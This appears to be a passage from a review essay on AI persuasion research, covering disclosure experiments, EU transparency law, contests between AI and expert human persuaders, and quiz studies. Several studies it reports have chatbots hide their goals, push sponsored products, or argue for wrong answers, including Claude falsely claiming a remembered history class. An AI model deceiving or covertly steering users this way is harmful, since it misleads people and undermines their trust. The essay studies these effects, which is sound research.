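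Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, 0.93 among those who saw the milder partisan warning and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The warnings therefore reduced the effect by 23% and 28%. Of the people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed it completely without a warning and 22.1% did so after the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general caution did, so the resistance seems to depend on which way people think the chatbot leans.

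DiGiuseppe and Robison found little evidence that people wrote less or dismissed the chatbot out of hand, though they had expected that people might. People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, much like the British participants who read their chatbot's instructions.

But the arguments they resisted were mostly good ones, at least by the standards of academic economics. The researchers also gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same chatbot, and found no significant difference between the parties in how much the warnings reduced persuasion. The facts about Altman were true, but the disclosure was one-sided because each party saw only the facts likely to put it off, much as Mills's politician chooses different reasons for different audiences.

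"Mistaken" also doesn't quite fit one of the six beliefs, that the federal government should cut spending in hard times as a household does. This is partly a claim about what governments ought to do, so someone who still believed it after hearing the economics may not have made a mistake.

### "Sponsored" labels in a bookshop

A sponsorship label discloses a commercial interest, which gives people a reason for caution. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such a label on 2,012 American e-book readers, who chose a book from a real catalogue and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books as sponsored.

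When participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share was similar, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books. In another group, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

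The difference of 5.7 percentage points wasn't significant, but the standard errors imply a wide interval, from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

In a check that is rare in this literature, participants also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then learned which books the system had promoted and chose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by a nonsignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third of people had kept the book at first, so a drop of 5 points is roughly one in seven of them. Most people therefore stood by their choice after the disclosure. This is some evidence of the endorsement that matters in Christman's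 account of autonomy, but it is weak because the alternative was a dollar and not the book they might otherwise have chosen.

### Why some disclosures work better than others

The three experiments measured different outcomes, so the percentages here allow only a rough comparison. For the bookshop experiment, the effect is the share of participants who chose a sponsored book minus the 26.8% who did so with the neutral chatbot.

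| What people learned | Effect without it | Effect with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| Some books are sponsored | 34.4 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points | 17% (not significant) |
| The chatbot favours the other party | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 | 28% |
| The AI's purpose and instructions | 13.1 points | 6.3 points | 52% |

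A disclosure has to give people information they don't already have, and the AI label doesn't. The information also has to bear on what the persuader is saying. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed which books were labeled "Sponsored" but didn't connect the label to the chatbot's descriptions. The chatbot tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller may discount the praise for it but has little reason to doubt the chatbot's remark that the memoir next to it is slow.

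By contrast, the British participants had read that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinion to move them towards a named position. They could apply this to every message. They had also read that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal, which is a reason for suspicion even if the goal is harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all this information together, so it is unclear from their data which part mattered most. Telling some participants the chatbot's purpose but not its instruction to conceal it would help to separate the two effects.

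The shoppers may instead have understood the label and not minded. They were choosing a free book, with no opinion to defend, and people who know that a shop is promoting a novel may still want to read it. But after the debriefing, the share keeping their book fell by as much in the labelled group as in the others, so some shoppers in the labelled group apparently learned something from the debriefing that the label hadn't made clear. I suspect both explanations are partly right.

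### What EU law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the disclosure that had no measurable effect on persuasion. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies must design chatbots so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

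The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. A company couldn't safely drop a chatbot's label just because nearly everyone in an online survey panel had recognized it as AI, especially if children or other vulnerable people might use the chatbot.

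The Commission hopes the label will help people adjust their trust and avoid manipulation, but a chatbot doesn't have to disclose its purpose. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom they are acting for. The Commission's examples include making bookings and negotiating contracts, so it is unclear whether this requirement covers a chatbot that only argues for a policy.

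Article 50(4) separately requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. It makes an exception if a human has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign might therefore be able to publish an AI-written leaflet without a label if a competent person had checked it properly.

As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarize it, Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labeled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target people, the advertisement must also explain the main criteria and logic used to select them. The two authors read the regulation as not covering AI chatbots, but they think its approach would suit chatbots better than a label about the source.

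| What the recipient learns | Article 50(1) | Regulation 2024/900 | Fuller disclosure in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Yes, unless obvious | No | Yes |
| Who is behind it | For AI agents | Yes | An unnamed campaign |
| It aims to persuade | No | Implied by "political advertisement" | Yes |
| Why it is addressing this person | No | Yes, if it uses personal data | No |
| Its instructions | No | No | Yes |

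Extending the advertising rules to chatbots would give people some of the information that mattered in the experiment, but nobody has tested whether a sponsor's name and the words "political advertisement" would be enough. People may also get used to a notice they see every day. A dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

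The European Commission points out that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a use of AI lawful. A chatbot that tells users it is an AI can still break the ban on manipulative systems.

### What a smaller effect says about legitimacy

If a chatbot hides its purpose and its effect halves once people know that purpose, it is natural to infer that concealment produced half of the original effect. On a trickery account of manipulation, this would count against the chatbot if people had falsely believed it was a neutral guide.

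But many of the British participants recognised the chatbot's aim without being told. People who saw no label already tended to agree that it had tried to influence them, averaging about 4.6 out of 7, and the full disclosure raised this only to about 5.2. Some of the lost persuasion may come from the disclosure itself. People tend to resist when they feel that somebody is trying to limit their freedom to make up their own minds, and a banner saying that a chatbot has been told to change their opinion is likely to provoke that resistance. Some participants may also have been as persuaded as everyone else but reluctant to admit it on the second questionnaire, having just read that the chatbot was meant to persuade them.

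Concealment doesn't always make a persuader more effective. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to hide its intent, it toned down its sales pitch. Fewer people could identify the books it had promoted, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%.

Whether resistance is an improvement depends on what people are resisting. An automated check rated 95.7% of the British chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so people who knew its purpose were mostly discounting true statements. That can be sensible, since a canvasser may choose true statements that favour one side. But the experiment can't distinguish sensible caution from a general refusal to listen, as these invented numbers show:

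| | Shift with no disclosure | Shift if disclosure sharpens judgement | Shift if disclosure causes blanket resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound case | 13 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Misleading case | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
| **Average** | **13** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

The average falls by half either way, but only sharper judgement makes the chatbot's success depend more on the quality of its arguments. The warnings about political bias show that disclosure can weaken accurate arguments. To find out whether it weakens misleading ones more, researchers would have to test both kinds with and without the disclosure.

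Persuasion that still works after a disclosure isn't necessarily legitimate. Someone who knows that an adviser earns a commission can still believe the adviser's false claim about a rival product.

### The same disclosure for a human advocate

These experiments don't show whether a hidden purpose matters more when the persuader is an AI. Human canvassers, salespeople and lobbyists might also lose half their effect if their listeners could read their briefing notes first. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same disclosure to a chatbot and a matched human advocate and measure the change in people's views. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

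The closest study is a survey experiment by the same two researchers, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). It asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them. In the description, either a human or a chatbot made the contact, and the stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

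People objected to both the AI and the persuasive aim. On a seven-point scale, replacing the human with a chatbot lowered acceptability by 0.58 in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and the aim of persuading lowered it by 0.50 and 0.57. People seem to have objected to the two for different reasons. The persuasive aim made people feel that the contact threatened their freedom to decide much more (by 0.87 and 0.79) than the AI did (by 0.19 and 0.27). The AI had a larger effect than the persuasive aim on agreement that campaigns shouldn't operate this way.

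Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no evidence that people mind a persuasive aim more in a chatbot than in a human. The published coefficients imply that the aim of persuading lowered the acceptability of a human campaigner by about 0.6 in the US and 0.7 in the UK, and that of a chatbot by about 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between the drops for human and chatbot isn't significant in either country.

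People also disapproved of the chatbot when it only offered information, so their objection to AI can't be just an objection to persuasion. It might be prejudice, or a reasonable wish to deal with someone who can answer for what they say. The survey doesn't show which, and public disapproval doesn't by itself give anyone a valid complaint. Participants were also judging a description of contact from an opposing campaign, and people who dislike the idea of a conversation may still find its arguments convincing. In both countries, replacing the human with a chatbot had no significant effect on how willing people were to take part.

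The missing experiment would need four groups, with participants talking to either an AI or a human advocate, with or without the disclosure. All participants should be told truthfully whether their partner is an AI or a human, so that only knowledge of the purpose varies for each persuader. The human advocates would need the same brief as the chatbot, including the instruction not to mention their goal, and participants in the disclosure groups would read that brief beforehand.

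Suppose disclosure cut the AI's effect from 13 points to 6, as it roughly did in Britain, but left the human's effect at 6. That would suggest that people already allow for a human campaigner's motives, and that the AI's whole advantage came from listeners who hadn't done the same for the chatbot. If disclosure also cut the human's effect, from 6 points to 3, both persuaders would have lost about half. Anyone who objected to the chatbot because it had gained from a hidden purpose would then have to object to the human too. The AI would still have lost more points, so the researchers would need to decide in advance whether to compare points or proportions.

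## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

To estimate the persuader effect, P, researchers need real human persuaders. In the early studies that had them, AI did about as well as the humans. In late 2022, for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to write short messages supporting a ban on public smoking or on assault weapons, and had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models, write others. Compared with a control group that read something unrelated, the AI messages raised support by 3.62 points for the smoking ban and 1.81 for the weapons ban. The human messages raised support by 3.36 and 2.35 points respectively.

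Neither difference was significant, but the interval for the smoking ban runs from −1.60 to +2.12, so the AI could have been anywhere from half as effective as the human writers to 60% more effective. The two kinds of message also seem to have worked differently. Nearly everyone assumed that a human had written what they read, yet readers thought the AI's messages came from someone more logical, better informed and less angry, and the human messages from someone more original and fonder of stories. If the parity argument requires the same shift *by the same means*, these differences make it doubtful that even this result counts as a tie.

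Political consultants should be harder to match than members of the public. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight American consultants and GPT-4 to write messages of under 200 words for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Among 4,955 readers, GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.01 points further than the consultants' when arguing for these positions and 2.35 points further when arguing against them.

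All eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's significant leads were all on right-leaning messages. It did 6.27 points better than the consultants when arguing against vaccine mandates, but no better when arguing for them. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so nothing obvious suggests they put less effort into them. They may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. A Republican campaign wouldn't normally hire a Democrat to write its messages, so the left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants were about equal.

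Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies from before June 2025 and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a lot between studies. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average does not cover later models.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and gave the models various persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than that basic instruction did. Since an AI can produce facts almost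 instantly, they predicted that it could surpass even elite human persuaders. Six of the researchers then helped run the contest that tested this prediction.

### The human side

Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* in June 2026 and revised it in November after a follow-up survey. The paper reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers registered their plans for all four before collecting data.

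Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. A chat platform then matched them with an AI or with a human persuader who was logged in. The two sides took turns writing, for two to ten turns, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI was one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and was told to argue mainly from information. The researchers hid from participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human, and measured effects against an active control.

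The researchers spent a lot of money and effort on the human persuaders, because a tie with bored or unskilled people would be weak evidence of what humans can do. Before the main contest, they held a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and they invited roughly the top tenth back. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

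| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

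The best four persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how their persuasive effect compared with the AI's.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps partly because they had more room to move toward it. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

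An average could hide a few exceptional humans, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. This gave 318 estimates, including two for each debater who later returned for coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. The estimation method pulls extreme values towards the group average, which is sensible when a debater has had only about 18 conversations but could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been by chance. The data are too noisy to rule out a single exceptional persuader, but they do rule out a whole class of them.

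The AI had one advantage in preparation. The researchers knew which instructions to give it from earlier work on tens of thousands of conversations, whereas the debaters had practised on real participants without learning how persuasive they had been. Later coaching made up for much of this difference.

### Donations and lasting effects

People can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

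The researchers had told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy that had worked well in an earlier study of political action. The canvassers had to type and rely on their experience with real donors. It is also easier to give away a pound just received in an online study than to make a monthly payment from one's own account. The result is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond attitude scales. It doesn't show that anybody came to care more about children, since participants could have cared just as much beforehand and only learned that small donations are useful.

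In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their attitudes, usually about ten months after the conversation but sometimes only five.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

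By the follow-up, most of the AI's effect had faded, but the small part that remained was still larger than the human effect, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI kept about a seventh of its original effect and the humans about a twentieth, but the human interval is also compatible with a quarter, so the results don't establish that AI persuasion is proportionally more durable. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither persuader had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, though people who had talked to the AI and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to return for the policy survey.

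### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess and Go players have learned from the programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

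The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the 1.0-point increase could easily have been due to chance (interval −0.5 to +2.5). The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

That lead is not directly comparable with the one in the earlier table, where the AI was only 4.6 points ahead of the same debaters before coaching, because the two figures come from different versions of the statistical model. The table pools the first three experiments and puts the AI's effect at about 12.9 points. For the coaching comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment, and it averaged 13.9 points over the first two. By that measure, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI before coaching and 4.1 points behind afterwards.

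The other way to close the gap was to restrict the AI's throughput, meaning how much text it could produce in a given time. The researchers delayed each of its replies by a random interval averaging about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. So each day the researchers set a new target length that would correct for the model's past messages:

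target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words. If the model averages 40 words over the second half, its overall average will be 50. The method matches only the average over the whole experiment, so an individual message could still be much longer than a debater's.

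The restricted AI averaged 55 words per message, compared with 59 for the coached debaters and 294 for the unrestricted AI. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's (interval 2.8 to 5.5), which left it tied with the coached debaters.

Because the researchers changed length and delay together, we don't know how much each contributed. An AI that sent long messages slowly, or short ones instantly, might have kept most of its lead. The restrictions also made the AI seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. If people discount arguments that they suspect came from an AI, they would have discounted the restricted version's arguments less, and the effect of lower throughput alone would be larger than 4.2 points.

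### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think high throughput helps mainly because it lets the AI fit more facts into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

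Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. Among the humans alone, persuaders were also more effective when they made more claims. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values or careful listening. Those conversations were no more effective than the fact-based ones.

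But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching gave the debaters about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies they went from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If only the count mattered, the AI should have kept a lead of several points. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they suited the conversation better. A regression in the paper also suggests this. With the restricted AI included, humans did 1.4 points better than an AI making the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to +3.0) just includes zero.

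It also isn't clear *why* claims persuade. Each one might add a little weight, or a persuader who makes 37 claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to this listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories showed no credible loss of effect when it used half as many words, which suggests that length alone does little if the best facts remain. The restricted AI lost more than four-fifths of its words per message, so it probably lost some of its best facts too.

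The most worrying result is that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with just as strong a feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

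These correlations don't prove that a false claim is as persuasive as a true one would be, or that lying is an effective strategy. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be more of a by-product of giving more information. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to make 25 claims will apparently include some inaccurate ones, and the listener usually won't notice.

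In the earlier calculation, a persuader deserved trust only if its success depended on the truth of its conclusion. If people can't tell which supporting claims are false, they contribute little to that dependence, and it has to come from whoever builds and instructs the AI. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises concerns about a similar situation. It is less of a problem where somebody can check the answer, as in contests about factual questions.

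### How much of the shift a human could have caused

The parity argument's first premise treats "would a human have caused the same shift?" as a yes-or-no question. The contest gives fractions instead. The AI moved people by about 13.9 points and the coached debaters by 9.7, so the best human group reproduced

9.7 / 13.9 ≈ 70%

of the shift. Random laypeople reproduced 4.7 / 13.9, or about a third.

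| Human alternative | Share of a 13.9-point AI effect | Share of a 12.9-point AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 34% | 36% |
| Professional canvassers | 50% | 53% |
| Tournament winners | 52% | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 60% | 64% |
| Coached elite debaters | 70% | 75% |

These shares change little whether the AI's effect was 12.9 or 13.9 points, but they double depending on which humans the AI is compared with. They are also considerably uncertain, since the interval for the coached debaters runs from 7.7 to 11.8 points, or from 55% to 85% of a 13.9-point effect, and that range doesn't include any uncertainty about the AI's effect.

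The fraction also depends on what the researchers measure and when. Canvassers reproduced about half of the AI's effect on attitudes but less than a third of its effect on donations (6.6p out of 21.3p). At the follow-up, human persuaders in general reproduced 0.4 points of the AI's remaining 1.9-point effect, about a fifth, but the true share is very uncertain because both estimates are so small.

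All these fractions describe what a human could have done in the same 14 minutes. Few people would otherwise have met a skilled persuader, so the share that a human would actually have caused is far smaller.

Some of the AI's extra four points may have come from people whom no debater would have moved at all. For these people there is no matching human influence, whatever the average is. Researchers can't identify them, because nobody can have a first conversation about the same issue with both persuaders. A defender of parity therefore can't say of each individual that 70% of the AI's influence is as legitimate as a debater's and that only the remaining 30% needs a separate justification.

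The AI's extra effect disappeared once it had to write like a person, which left the two sides tied. This suggests that if a coached debater's influence would have been legitimate, and nothing else separates the two morally, any objection to the AI's larger effect must be to its throughput.

### Strangers at keyboards

Having to type may have kept the human debaters from performing at their best. A debater took about 95 seconds to send 54 words. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater talking aloud could have said nearly 240 words in that time, close to the AI's 294. Much of the human limit reported in the experiment is therefore due to typing speed.

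The AI might still win a spoken contest, because speakers don't have time to look up statistics and more words need not mean more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which video messages were only slightly more persuasive than text. But the result doesn't show that the AI would beat these debaters in a spoken debate.

Even in text, human campaigners would normally have more help than the platform allowed. It disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 well-researched words in a few seconds, which is much closer to the AI's pace. Some of the gap might therefore close without any restriction on the AI.

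The persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. Someone's sister or doctor may have an influence that doesn't depend on making 37 claims, and the contest didn't test the AI against people like that. This matters a great deal for values, since people probably get more of their values from family and friends than from debaters. The ten topics were policy questions that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well.

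Participants had agreed to take part and were paid. The payment probably increased both persuaders' effects, but it may have helped the AI more, because an unpaid reader might stop reading a series of 300-word messages.

The experiment hid the source, so the AI's leads may also not hold in practice, where an AI will often have to identify itself. If disclosure reduced the AI's effect by 1.04 points, the estimate from the written policy messages, the AI would keep most of its 4.6-point lead over the debaters, but a reduction of 5.88 points, as in the COVID-19 conversations, would exceed the lead.

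### Whether throughput is a fair advantage

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits that produced the tie "artificial constraints". That is true of how people use chatbots, since nobody asks a chatbot to wait a minute and a half before answering. But whether an advantage is fair is a matter between the persuaders. A debater might complain of having to compete against something that writes instantly, but the listener can't. Whether the influence was legitimate depends on what the AI's throughput did to the listener.

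On the favourable view, the AI gave the listener more evidence. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford argues that such research is good news about human reason. He says chatbots have no magic words, and the tricks that psychologists have studied for decades work less well than giving people relevant facts. He compares chatbots to books, which have always been able to contain lies but haven't made people believe just anything. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a reply he made after the contest appeared, in which he similarly argues that if persuasion needs evidence, reality will ultimately limit what people can be persuaded of.

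If the claims are true and relevant, this seems right, and the AI's extra four points are no more suspicious than the extra influence of a well-read friend. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting chatbots that give them false information, but they would first have to find out that it was false, and in the contest they mostly couldn't tell. They might learn over months, from journalists or from being embarrassed in front of colleagues, but that wouldn't protect them during the conversation.

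The unfavourable view is that high throughput leaves people less chance to think of objections. People talking to a debater waited a minute and a half between messages, with nothing to do but think about the last one. The AI removed that wait, so people talking to it had to decide to stop and think with the next message already on the screen. They still had time to do so, because 294 words take a little over a minute to read at an ordinary speed and the platform closed a conversation only after four minutes without a reply.

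Listeners also had much more to think about, since 37 claims in a six-turn conversation come to about six per message. A listener could perhaps check one of them in four minutes and would have to trust or ignore the other five. The results on accuracy suggest that people tend to trust them.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against the unfavourable view. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, so if the AI had succeeded by overwhelming its listeners, its effect should have shrunk proportionally more than the humans' did. It didn't, but this is a weak test because the human effect was so close to zero at the follow-up.

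A better experiment would separate the restrictions on message length and time. Researchers could independently vary whether the AI's messages are long or short and whether they arrive instantly or after a pause. They could also have the AI argue from accurate claims with some participants and from subtly false ones with others. If a pause made the false case less persuasive but didn't affect the accurate one, instant delivery would have been helping the AI persuade people of falsehoods they would otherwise have caught. If a pause affected neither, the objection about time would be much weaker, and any remaining objection would have to be about how much the AI says.

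Giving someone a large number of claims can be objectionable even if every claim is true. A lawyer who hands over ten boxes of documents the evening before a trial gives the other side more evidence than a lawyer who hands over one folder, but makes it harder to use. The same ten boxes would help if they arrived a month earlier. A chatbot's 37 claims could likewise help or hinder a person, depending on whether the person can go back over them, ask for sources and take a few days to decide.

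## Contests in which the right answer is known

When a question has a known right answer, as in a quiz or a choice between two savings products, researchers can count how often persuasion left people better or worse off. They can also have the same persuader argue for the right answer with some people and the wrong one with others, which shows how much its success depends on being right. When a chatbot changes someone's view of a tax policy, researchers can't tell whether it did the person any good, because they don't know what the person ought to think.

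### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for a ten-question quiz with two answers to choose from per question. Some questions were trivia, some offered a true answer and an invented one (such as "Port Alba" as the capital of Vanuatu), and some asked for predictions about the next two weeks, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise. About 180 people took the quiz alone. About 350 chatted with a human persuader for two to three minutes per question, and about 350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

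Everybody received £5. The 50 most persuasive humans won another £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner and the 25 most accurate without one.

| Persuader | Argued for | Quiz takers who followed | Correct answers | Change from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
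| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |

(When persuaders argued for the "right" answer to a forecasting question, they followed the recent trend, which didn't always continue. That is why the two middle columns don't match exactly.)

Claude's lead over human persuaders was 10.3 percentage points when it deceived people but only 3.5 when it told them the truth. The smaller lead lost statistical significance when the researchers dropped the 12 questions that nearly everyone could answer without help.

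Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that Claude raised people's earnings when it was truthful and lowered them when it was deceptive. They infer this from the accuracy of people's answers, because earnings can't be separated by condition. Prizes depended on the whole quiz, and every quiz taker with a partner faced both truthful and deceptive persuasion.

About half of the attempts were truthful and half deceptive, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. People with a human partner averaged 70.2% correct, the same as people working alone, and people with Claude averaged about 68.8%. People with a partner were more confident in their answers, though no more accurate. Confidence averaged 66.5% among people working alone, 75.3% with a human and 78.9% with Claude.

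### A second model

Schoenegger and colleagues later ran the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, as the persuader for 374 people. Only the trivia questions and the questions with an invented alternative appeared in both experiments, so those allow the fairest comparison:

| Persuader | Followed when truthful | Followed when deceptive | Chance that an answer is right if the quiz taker followed |
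|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.8% | 28.2% | 76% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% | 70% |

DeepSeek's lead over the humans is about 2 percentage points for truthful persuasion, which could easily be chance. Its lead of 6.5 points for deceptive persuasion is harder to explain by chance, although the researchers recruited DeepSeek's audience separately.

The last column applies the earlier formula, *a* / (*a* + *b*), to real data. Agreeing with Claude afterwards was slightly weaker evidence of being right than agreeing with a human. The more persuasive the source, the weaker its success was as evidence of the truth, though the differences are modest. All three figures also partly reflect what people already knew.

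### Repetition and conviction

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. The humans were as effective at the end as at the start.

One possible reason is that quiz takers grew tired of Claude's style. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated phrases and rhetorical habits, and it found about 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for the human persuaders. Suspicion of AI seems less likely. About half of the people with a human partner wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and they were no less compliant than the rest, though this comparison is exploratory and involves only about 320 people.

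Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the humans used hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the AI models did, while the models used more words like "absolutely" and "completely". Listeners may take certainty as a sign of knowledge, which is sensible if a speaker is less certain when wrong. But these persuaders had to sound convincing whether their answer was right or wrong. In one conversation, Claude denied that Darwin had sailed on the *Beagle* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. The researchers suggest that such emphatic language may backfire when listeners know the answer, which could also help explain the decline.

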